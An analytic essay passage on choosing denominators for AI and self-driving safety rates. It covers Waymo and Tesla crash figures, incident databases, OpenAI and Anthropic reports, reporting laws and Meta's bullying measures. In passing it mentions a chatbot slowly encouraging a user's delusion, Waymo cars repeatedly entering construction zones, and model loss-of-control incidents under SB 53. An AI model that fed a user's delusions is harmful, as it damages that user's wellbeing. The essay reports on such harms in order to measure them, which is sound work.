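Tesla also revised its past reports in January 2022, according to *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (Goodall, 2023). The company replaced its three categories of driving with two, with and without Autopilot, and some figures changed slightly. A trend calculated from both old and new copies of the reports would partly reflect this revision.

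Tesla has since moved closer to the method Goodall recommended. Its *Article 39*, a dashboard on its newer driver-assistance system, gives separate crash rates for four classes of road. Tesla acknowledges there that the fleet-wide studies don't control for traffic density, among other factors.

Tesla reports miles per crash instead of crashes per mile, which makes improvements harder to compare. Waymo gives an example in which one system goes 1 million miles between crashes against a benchmark of 750,000, and another goes 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000. Both beat their benchmarks by 250,000 miles, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile than its benchmark and the second has 50% fewer.

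### What crashes per mile leave out

A crash rate per mile doesn't show who caused the crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examines 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo and in which someone was hurt or an airbag went off. Many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. When the Waymos made mistakes, they were nearly always too cautious, as when one stopped on a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge. An engineer would learn more from that pattern than from the rate. However, leaving fault out of the rate prevents the company from lowering it by blaming someone else.

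The rate also counts empty miles the same as miles with passengers. According to TechSpot, nearly half of Waymo's miles in one recent study had no passengers. If that were true of all its driving, dividing by occupied miles would roughly double Waymo's rate to 1.3, still nearly two thirds below the human benchmark. Empty cars also lower the injury count because nobody is inside to be hurt. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to people outside the car, and that airbags go off whether or not the car is empty. This reply is fairly strong because crashes with airbag deployments fell by a similar amount.

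Speed is harder to adjust for. Half of the Waymo crashes in that study were on streets with limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo matches its benchmark by area, so the benchmark may not account for the difference between a slow side street and a fast main road a block away.

Comparisons can also go wrong when one rate counts crashes and the other counts crashed vehicles. In 2022, American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the second figure. A fleet that drove exactly like the average human would seem to crash nearly twice as often if it were compared with the first.

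The threshold for reporting a crash can also change. Until June 2025, American regulators required self-driving companies to report any crash with property damage. They then stopped requiring reports of many crashes with less than $1,000 of damage, but still required them when the self-driving car hit something. Waymo (2025) stopped comparing its minor crashes with human ones because no human data follow the new rule. Anyone who plotted all reported crashes across that date could mistake the rule change for safer driving. Injury and airbag crashes still have to be reported, so Waymo expects no effect on its main figures.

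Most reported crashes are minor. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group that insurers fund, estimated that only 22% of 736 crashes of self-driving cars were serious enough for a police report (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*). Comparing all 736 with police-reported crashes of human drivers would have made the self-driving cars look several times worse than they were.

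Another weakness of Waymo's headline figure is that it pools all driverless miles since the service began. Waymo explains that splitting them by software version would leave too few crashes for firm conclusions. But pooling can hide a recent rise in the injury rate. If the rate had been 0.67 for the first 221 million miles and then doubled for the latest 50 million, the overall reduction would still be 79%. A quarterly rate would be noisier but would reveal the change much sooner.

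Some dangerous events never enter the numerator of a crash rate. California's ban followed two incidents in early November 2026. In one, three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone, and in the other, a Waymo tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said its recent encounters with freeway construction zones involved no collisions or injuries. These encounters therefore add miles to the denominator but no injury crashes to the numerator.

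### Santoro's denominator problem

Most AI systems have no record of use comparable to a vehicle's mileage. Santoro (2026) describes the consequences in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*. If reported harms double in a year, AI systems may be failing more often, but people may also be reporting more of the failures, detection may have improved, or twice as much AI may be in use. If use more than doubled, reports per unit of use fell. These explanations call for different policies, and the count alone can't distinguish them.

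American companies must report self-driving car crashes, but as Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) points out, most don't disclose their miles. IIHS could calculate rates only for Waymo. It also found 50 crashes serious enough for a police report involving Cruise vehicles and 10 involving Zoox vehicles, but without mileage nobody can tell which fleet was safer. Santoro is therefore too generous in describing self-driving cars as the one kind of AI for which this problem largely does not exist.

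In hiring, the available denominator can be the wrong one. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants. That is a share of companies, but discrimination affects applicants, so the useful denominator would be the number of hiring decisions that AI shaped, which no regulator collects. The denominator is even harder to choose for deepfakes, because it could be the number of fakes people make, the number of people who see them, or the number of situations in which one could do harm.

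Santoro spends most time on healthcare, where hospitals already record adverse events and the stakes are high. He proposes three possible denominators:

- Every output of the AI system, such as a risk score, whether or not a clinician sees it.
- Every decision in which the system makes a recommendation and a clinician responds.
- Every patient encounter in which an AI system is active in any way.

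The choice would make a large difference. In this invented example, a hospital records ten adverse events in a month that may involve AI.

| Denominator | Total in the month | Adverse events per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| AI outputs | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| AI-assisted decisions | 50,000 | 20 |
| Patient encounters | 8,000 | 125 |

A hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs, most of which no one looks at. A hospital that set its software to recalculate risk scores every hour instead of every four hours would cut its rate per output by up to three quarters without helping any patients. Encounters are the easiest to count from existing records, but the total includes visits in which AI played a trivial part. Decisions seem to me the best of the three denominators, because they are the points at which AI can change a patient's care, but most hospitals would first have to start recording them.

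Santoro cautions that even a perfect count of adverse events per AI-assisted decision wouldn't show that AI caused the events. Sicker patients may get more AI-assisted decisions, so a hospital would need to compare similar patients with and without AI. He also wants rates split by race, gender, insurance status and type of care, because an average can hide harm to one group.

### Incident databases and the news

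The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reported harms, built largely from news stories. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project that uses a language model to sort the database's entries by kind of risk, cause and severity. This makes the incident counts easier to analyse, but the tracker has no data on how much AI systems are used, so it cannot turn those counts into rates.

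Classifying the incidents in the numerator is difficult. In a pilot, two experts independently classified ten incidents, and their agreement on severity scored 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. With improved instructions, the best language model, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with the experts' final labels at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other. This result is encouraging but weak evidence, because there were only ten incidents and the team had revised the instructions using those same ten. The team plans to reclassify the whole database with the new model, which is the right choice because using it only for new incidents could create a false trend.

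A larger problem is that an incident generally has to interest a journalist before it can enter the database and be classified. If AI caused 1,000 harms of some kind each year, and the press covered 2% of them in the first year and 4% in the second, the database would add 20 incidents in the first year and 40 in the second with no change in harm. Coverage could also fall once a type of failure became too routine to be news, and the database would then show an improvement even if the harm continued at the same rate.

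News outlets are more likely to report harms that are public from the start, such as a fake video of a politician, than harms that happen in private. If a chatbot slowly encourages a user's delusion, the case may never become known unless a family goes to court. Well-known companies also attract more reporting than obscure ones, so a count of incidents by company partly reflects how well known each company is.

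Turning the counts into percentages doesn't help. If a database has 100 incidents, 30 of them about discrimination, and then gains 100 about deepfakes, discrimination falls from 30% to 15% of the total even though the 30 cases are still there. This is dilution again, but here the added events are harmful ones of another kind.

MIT researchers are also working with the AI Incident Database and Arcadia Impact on the project that Santoro advises. It aims to estimate the rate of harm and the scale of deployment for each type of incident, and to assign each type a phase, from rare to endemic. Rough estimates of use would be an advance, provided the project publishes how uncertain they are.

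### Bans and child-safety reports

AI companies know how much people use their products, but they often publish safety counts without usage figures. Anthropic reports how many accounts it has banned, how many users appealed, how many appeals succeeded, and how often it reported child sexual abuse material to the authorities. The number of bans can rise because more people misuse Claude, because Anthropic catches more of them, or because one spammer has opened thousands of accounts. Without the total number of accounts, readers can't calculate what share Anthropic banned.

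The share of bans reversed on appeal doesn't measure the share that were wrong. Suppose a company bans 1,000,000 accounts, 50,000 users appeal, and 2,000 get their accounts back. The company could report that it reversed 4% of the appealed bans or 0.2% of all bans. Some wrongly banned users never appeal, and spammers who open another account instead of appealing lower the second figure.

Anthropic does publish denominators for tests it designs itself. Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of attempts at a set of 61 harmful coding requests, up from 66.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Because the set of requests is fixed, the comparison doesn't measure how often people make such requests. The ban figures might help to measure that if Anthropic published the number of active accounts next to them.

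OpenAI's child-safety figures show why a count of reports is more useful alongside a usage total. American companies must report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. OpenAI sent about 950 reports in the first half of 2024 and about 75,000 in the first half of 2025, a 79-fold increase. It attributed the rise to more review capacity, more places in its products to upload images, and growth in use.

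Growth in use can explain only part of this increase. ChatGPT's daily messages rose almost sixfold in the year to June 2025, so reports per message rose about 14-fold. But the 2024 reports covered about 3,250 pieces of content, more than three per report, and the 2025 reports covered about 74,600, roughly one per report. The number of pieces of content reported therefore rose 23-fold, or about fourfold per message. Most of the apparent increase in reports comes from heavier use and a change in how much content each report covered.

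The remaining fourfold rise could still reflect more abuse, but it could also reflect image uploads and better detection, as OpenAI suggests. A rate per uploaded image would help to separate these explanations, because text messages can't contain the images that a scanner looks for. A company that improves its detection should expect its count to rise, and critics who treat every rise as a failure give it a reason to put less effort into detection.

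### What the law asks companies to count

Several new laws require AI companies to report incidents, but none of those in the table requires them to report how much people used the system.

| Law | What the company reports | Status | Usage figure required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | How many times a year its companion chatbot referred users to crisis services | Took effect in January 2026; first reports due from July 2027 | No |
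| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents involving the most powerful models, normally within 15 days | Took effect in January 2026 | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents, normally within 15 days | Due in August 2026 under the original Act; the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 | No |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents, without undue delay | Obligation began in August 2025 | No |

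SB 243 has the most obvious denominator problem because it requires an annual total of referrals. Chatbots are also supposed to make referrals when users mention suicide. A low total could mean that few users were in distress, that the service was small, or that the chatbot failed to offer help. The total would be more informative if the law also required the number of users and the number of conversations in which the company detected suicidal thoughts. Dividing referrals by those conversations would give a conditional rate, but a company that missed most of the risky conversations could still report a high rate.

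SB 53 covers events such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the authorities within 24 hours. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized annual summary. One report of an incident this severe is enough reason to investigate, even without a denominator. But anyone who later used the summaries to argue that frontier AI was becoming safer or more dangerous would need one.

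The EU's rules for high-risk systems cover uses such as hiring and some medical devices. Santoro gives August 2026 as the starting date for incident reporting, as in the original Act. The Commission's proposal would postpone the main requirements for high-risk systems until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The reporting duty depends on which systems count as high-risk, so delaying those rules would in practice delay the reports too. Regulators who want to compare systems later could use the time to decide which usage totals to collect.

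### The case for plain counts

The main advantage of a count is that, unlike a rate, it doesn't fall when harmless use grows. The response to a severe event often shouldn't depend on the rate. For example, a hospital investigates a death from the wrong drug whether it treated a thousand patients that year or a million.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway service an imminent hazard because of "recurring incursions" into active construction zones, including similar incidents in May. It did so without waiting for someone to get hurt or calculating incursions per million miles. Waymo's injury rate was low, but that did not remove the danger that this specific fault could kill a construction worker.

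Rates for the worst events may also take years to become informative. Scanlon and colleagues calculate that showing a 25% reduction in fatal freeway crashes would take 8.4 to 21.4 billion miles, depending on the city. Showing even a 75% reduction would take 0.7 to 1.9 billion miles, several times the total driverless miles in Waymo's data. Until then, investigators can learn far more by studying each fatal crash than by calculating a rate with a huge margin of error.

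The drawback of a count is that it rises as a company drives more, even if its crash rate stays the same. If Waymo drove ten times as far with the same injury rate, its 182 or so injury crashes would become about 1,800, and a newspaper could truthfully report a tenfold increase. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers covering that longer distance would have had about 10,000 injury crashes.

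## Choosing a denominator and guarding against a convenient choice

The right denominator for a safety rate depends on what the reader wants to know, and some questions call for a plain count instead.

### Four questions and their denominators

| Question | Figure to use | Best argument for it | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the model change? | Conditional rate or fixed-mix rate | Growth in a harmless segment can't lower it | It depends on the detector or the list of segments, and it ignores growth in risky use |
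| How many people are affected? | User rate, with the number of affected users | A person's harmless messages can't hide a harmful one | It rises when people use the service more, and one mild event counts as much as fifty serious ones |
| How much harm reaches society? | Count | Harmless use can't dilute it | It rises with growth and with better detection |
| What does one more use risk? | Rate per use, such as per message, task or mile | It matches the decision a user faces | The average use may be much safer or riskier than the one in question |

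Safety measures can move in opposite directions. In the invented service where coding grew from 20% to 70% of requests, the fixed-mix rate and the number of harmful replies both rose, but the chance that a random request got a harmful reply halved.

An engineer deciding whether to keep a new model needs the fixed-mix rate, or a replay of the same conversations with both models. The fixed-mix rate's weakness is that the developer chooses the segments and could change them after seeing the results. Publishing the list of segments in advance prevents this.

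If people double their use of an unchanged chatbot, more of them will receive a harmful reply, so the user rate will make the product look worse. Because those people are still affected, it is better to publish the average use per person alongside the user rate than to drop the rate. A harder problem is that companies count accounts rather than people, so someone with three accounts may be counted three times.

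Counts suit crisis services and courts, which deal with cases one at a time. But one company's count can move in the opposite direction to society's total. Suppose a million people switch from a chatbot that harms 300 of every 100,000 users to one that harms 200. The second company's count rises by 2,000, while the total for both companies falls by 1,000.

For someone about to use a chatbot, the rate per use is the natural figure, but it should come from the segment that matches their use. In month 2 of the invented service, the overall rate was 20.1 per 100,000 but the rate for chat was 60, so a person with a personal question faced about three times the average risk.

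Even one company may need several denominators. Meta reports most kinds of harmful content as a share of all views, because it assumes that harm is proportional to how often people see the content. According to *Prevalence*, a page explaining its methods, Meta reports fake accounts as a share of monthly active accounts, because it considers a fake account harmful even if nobody comes across it.

### How a rate can fall without less harm

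The next table uses the same imaginary service, with 80,000 weekly users, 400,000 conversations and 2,000,000 replies, 500 of them harmful. Only the method of counting changes from row to row. The rates are per 100,000.

| Change in method | Old rate | New rate | An ordinary reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include 3,000,000 harmless background calls, such as those that write chat titles | 25 | 10 | The developer wants to cover everything the model writes |
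| Count replies instead of users | 225 | 25 | Replies are easier to sample |
| Split each conversation in two | 60 | 30 | People often change the subject after a long pause |
| Count daily users instead of weekly ones | 225 | 75 | Daily figures reveal faults sooner |
| Leave out a companion app with 100,000 replies, 300 of them harmful | 25 | 10.5 | The app has its own safety report |

The third row assumes that all the harmful replies in a conversation fall in the same half. If every affected conversation had harmful replies in both halves, the rate would stay at 60. The fourth row assumes that 40,000 people use the service on an average day and 30 of them receive a harmful reply.

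The effects multiply. A company that switched its denominator from weekly users to replies, added the background calls and left out the companion app would cut its reported rate from 225 per 100,000 to about 4, even though the chatbot had sent the same 500 harmful replies to the same 180 people.

Changes like this do happen. Tesla replaced its three categories of driving with two in 2022. American regulators stopped requiring reports of many minor self-driving crashes in 2025. Claude Code splits work into smaller calls, which Anthropic's Economic Index labels as separate tasks. None of these examples shows that a company chose a method to improve its figures, and the second was a decision by regulators.

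Some choices of denominator make a company's rates look worse. OpenAI leaves Codex and enterprise traffic out of the rates it forecasts for ChatGPT. Including that traffic would probably have lowered its rates of sexual content and emotional reliance.

Companies benefit from low harm rates, so they have an incentive to choose methods that produce them. But the incentive exists whether or not a company acts on it, so it can't show why a company made a particular choice. Internal emails or testimony are better evidence. A long run of method changes that all lower the rate would also be suspicious. If each change were equally likely to raise or lower the rate, five in a row would lower it only about 3% of the time. A reader can apply this test only if the company discloses every change.

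### Meta's two measures of bullying

A legal dispute over Instagram has made public some evidence about motive. The Tennessee Attorney General's *Civil Enforcement Complaint* compares two of Meta's own measures from roughly the same period in 2021.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Instagram views that showed content breaking the rules on bullying and harassment | 0.05% to 0.06% |
| Users who said they had witnessed bullying on Instagram in the past seven days | 28.3% |
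| Users who said they had been the target | 8.1% |
| Users aged 13 to 15 who said they had been the target | 10.8% |

The first two figures could both be right, even if Meta and its users defined bullying in the same way. If 0.055% of views show bullying, a person who views about 600 posts a week, or 86 a day, has a 28% chance of seeing it at least once that week.

The view rate covers only content that breaks Meta's rules. The Hindu's *Facebook gives estimate of bullying, harassment on its platforms for first time* (2021) reports that the rate also left out cases in which Meta needed more information, such as a user's report, to judge the content. The rate doesn't cover private messages either.

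In October 2021, Arturo Bejar, a former director of engineering at Facebook who later worked as a consultant for Instagram, emailed Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the gap. The email is among the papers Bejar gave to the US Senate (Bejar, 2023, *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents*). In it, he describes a stranger telling his 16-year-old daughter to "get back to the kitchen" under a post about cars. The comment upset her but was far from breaking any rule. Bejar asked whether enforcing the rules might address only a single-digit percentage of what harmed people, and noted that nobody at the company knew the real share.

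Bejar's email also used the wrong denominator. It said 21.8% of 13- to 15-year-olds had been bullied, about twice the 10.8% in the complaint. The survey had asked people their age only if they reported a bad experience in the past week, so the 21.8% is a share of teenagers who reported one, while the 10.8% is a share of all teenagers on Instagram. He explains the mistake in his notes and says company researchers had given him the unadjusted numbers.

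Meta counts views because the number of posts doesn't show how many people saw them. It also acknowledges that a small percentage of so many views can have a large impact. A spokesman told The Washington Times (2023) that surveys like Bejar's had led to new features, including warnings on comments. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, was more dismissive when lawyers questioned him about a 2021 survey result on nude images, calling surveys that rely on self-reports "notoriously problematic" (Rozen, 2026, *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude*).

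People forget when things happened and disagree about what counts as bullying. To limit the first problem, the survey let people answer "Yes, but more than 7 days ago", as slides published by the Molly Rose Foundation show. Meta's researchers had included this option in an earlier survey to stop people from reporting old events as recent. The view rate has no similar correction for harm that falls outside the rules. A company needs the survey to learn how many users are bullied, but the view rate is better for checking how well it enforces its rules.

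The complaint's strongest evidence of motive is testimony from the former director of engineering, who said he believed Meta's leaders focused on the view rate because it gave a distorted picture of safety. This is only an informed opinion, and in the 2021 email he had written that Zuckerberg and his team cared deeply about users. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids* argues that Meta has "every incentive" to define harm narrowly, but this argument is only about incentives. State attorneys general went further in a court filing quoted in MLex's *US state AGs push back on Meta arguments* (2025), alleging that Meta promoted the view rate while suppressing a survey that conflicted with it.

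*Order Denying Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) let the states' deception claims go to trial. One disputed statement was Zuckerberg's description of Meta's reporting on harmful content as a "model". Meta settled in August, the week after the trial began, so there was no verdict on why it had preferred one measure to the other. It agreed to pay $17 billion to resolve claims by 47 states (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

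### What a checkable report contains

With seven pieces of information, a reader could detect most of the changes in method described above. The table applies them to OpenAI's October 2025 figures on distress among ChatGPT users.

| What the report should give | What OpenAI gave |
|---|---|
| The raw numerator and denominator | Percentages only |
| Rates in two units, with one definition | Rates for users and messages, but with a broader definition of suicidal signs for messages |
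| The products and plans included | ChatGPT, with no list of plans |
| A table of segments | Separate figures for three kinds of distress, but none by age, country or kind of use |
| A fixed-mix rate, or a conditional one | Falls of 65% to 80% in conditional rates, without the starting rates |
| Intervals that allow for clustering | None |
| Old figures restated when a definition changes | A warning that future figures may not be comparable |

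OpenAI did well to publish rates in two units, which let readers see that flagged messages cluster among certain users. It also gave sample sizes for its expert reviews: 677 for mental health, 630 for suicide and self-harm, and 507 for emotional reliance. It gave none for its estimates from real traffic, so readers can't calculate confidence intervals for them.

The last row will matter more as OpenAI publishes further figures. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as it refines its definitions, as its methods mature and as users behave differently. If the share of users with signs of psychosis or mania rose from 0.07% to 0.10%, a reader couldn't tell whether users were behaving differently or OpenAI had changed how it defines or measures those signs.

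Restating the old figure would help a lot. Suppose a new detector finds signs of psychosis or mania in 0.09% of users in the same week that the old one found them in 0.07%. If the new detector finds 0.10% a year later, the rise measured by the new detector alone is about 11%, but comparing the published figures, 0.07% and 0.10%, would give 43%. A developer that deletes old conversations for privacy can't relabel them later, but it can run both detectors side by side for a few weeks before retiring the old one.

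Readers can use the segment table to check the fixed-mix rate. The table should also include the date the developer last changed the rules for sorting requests, and a separate row for each new product from its first month, even if the developer leaves that product out of the headline rate.

Segments can also be groups of people, as in the breakdown Santoro wants for hospital patients. He argues that descriptions of a system's training data are not enough to audit it for fairness. For chatbots, age is probably the most urgent breakdown, since regulators worry most about harms involving teenagers.

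### Safety indicators under UL 4600

A report can pass this checklist without showing whether the rate is good enough. UL 4600, the standard for self-driving cars and similar products, addresses this with safety performance indicators, which tie each threshold to a specific claim in the safety case. Developers still choose the metrics and thresholds, so they can still choose a bad denominator, but writing down the claim makes it easier to notice when the metric doesn't fit.

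UL 4600 wasn't written for chatbots, though a chatbot developer could borrow the method. The imaginary service's single indicator, fewer than 30 harmful replies per 100,000, kept passing after 1,000,000 coding replies a week had diluted the rate. Three narrower indicators would have done better:

- Fewer than 45 of every 100,000 replies in consumer chat are harmful.
- Fewer than 250 of every 100,000 weekly users receive a harmful reply.
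- Coding makes up between 25% and 35% of replies.

In the original week, the service passed all three indicators, with values of 40, 225 and 30%. After programmers arrived, coding made up 53% of replies, so the service would have failed the third indicator immediately. If the 200 additional harmful replies were all in consumer chat, it would also have failed the first, at about 57 per 100,000.

The third indicator tests an assumption about traffic on which the rest of the safety case depends. It doesn't measure harm, and crossing its limit would only prompt the team to review the case. Changing a denominator should also prompt a review. A switch from users to messages changes the claim, so the developer should have to argue for the new claim and set a new threshold.

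### What outside reviewers can see

Outsiders can check a company's choices only if it discloses enough about how people use its products. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, scores AI developers on what they make public. One of its questions is which products supplied the usage data for training. The center's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives Anthropic no point for its answer on the Claude 4 models. Anthropic had disclosed that it trained on data from users who opted in, but the reviewers couldn't tell which products this covered or whether it meant only the consumer chatbot.

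The question is about training, so the score doesn't measure how well Anthropic reports harm. But a harm rate "for Claude" would be ambiguous in the same way, because the reader wouldn't know whether it included Claude Code or the API. A short statement would fix this, like the index's one-sentence model answer, which names a chatbot and a social media platform as the only two sources.

An index of this kind measures disclosure, so a company's score doesn't show how safe its product is. Auditors with access to internal data can check more. For Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022), outside assessors examined how Meta had calculated its published figures on harmful content. They cautioned that "different but acceptable measurement techniques" can produce materially different results. Auditors can therefore approve the calculation of a rate per view without considering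 whether a rate per user would have been more informative.

The 2026 settlement gives an auditor a broader role. OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026) reports that Meta must hire an outside auditor, who will have "expansive access to information and resources" and may contact the states' attorneys general. The settlement also bars Meta from making misleading statements about its safety features. With this access, the auditor could ask Meta to report the same harm in a second unit, which would test the choice of denominator as well as the calculation.

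### Secrecy, privacy and small segments

Companies have reasons to withhold some of this information. Anthropic told the index's reviewers that it kept the size and composition of its training data secret to protect its competitive advantages and intellectual property. A developer could make a similar case about traffic, since a breakdown by segment would show rivals which products are growing.

This objection is somewhat persuasive for a small company with a few large customers, but much less so for the biggest developers, which already publish a lot about how their products are used. OpenAI releases the share of ChatGPT requests on each topic, and Anthropic publishes the share of Claude conversations about coding. Waymo publishes its mileage for each area. Adding a harm rate to the published shares would reveal little about the business.

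Coarse figures would often be enough. The index gives developers credit for reporting the size of a training dataset to one significant figure. A developer could also set the first month's totals to 100 and report later months relative to them. For the invented service with chat and coding, requests would go from 100 to 300 and harmful replies from 100 to 149. Readers would learn that harmful replies had grown by about half while the rate fell, without learning how many requests the service handles. An auditor could check the real totals confidentially.

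Secrecy may also put organisations at a greater disadvantage. Santoro reports that several insurers, including AIG and WR Berkley, have asked regulators for permission to limit their exposure to AI-related claims. He expects this pressure to favour organisations that can demonstrate measurable safety outcomes.

Privacy is a stronger objection to collecting some data than to publishing totals. A table with thousands of events in each row identifies nobody, and a developer can merge rows that cover only a few people. But to calculate a rate per user, a developer has to link each person's conversations, which some privacy rules and product designs prevent. The Claude study of disempowerment looked at each conversation in isolation for this reason, so it couldn't count users.

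Instagram faces the same difficulty with private messages. Most sexually explicit images were sent that way, according to Mosseri's testimony, and many people don't want the company to read their messages. Surveys can partly get around this. In the 2021 survey that Rozen describes, 19% of users aged 13 to 15 reported unwanted nude images, without Meta having to read any messages. A chatbot developer could ask a random sample of users whether a reply had upset or misled them, though people who have come to believe something false won't report it.

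Small segments produce noisy rates, and a company may reasonably fear headlines about a jump from one harmful reply to three. This is a reason to publish the uncertainty along with the rates. When violations are too rare for a precise estimate, Meta gives only an upper limit and warns that small changes in it may not be real. A developer that found no harmful replies in a random sample of 40,000 coding requests could report with 95% confidence that the rate was below 7.5 per 100,000. It could also combine several months of data, if it chose the number of months before looking at the results.
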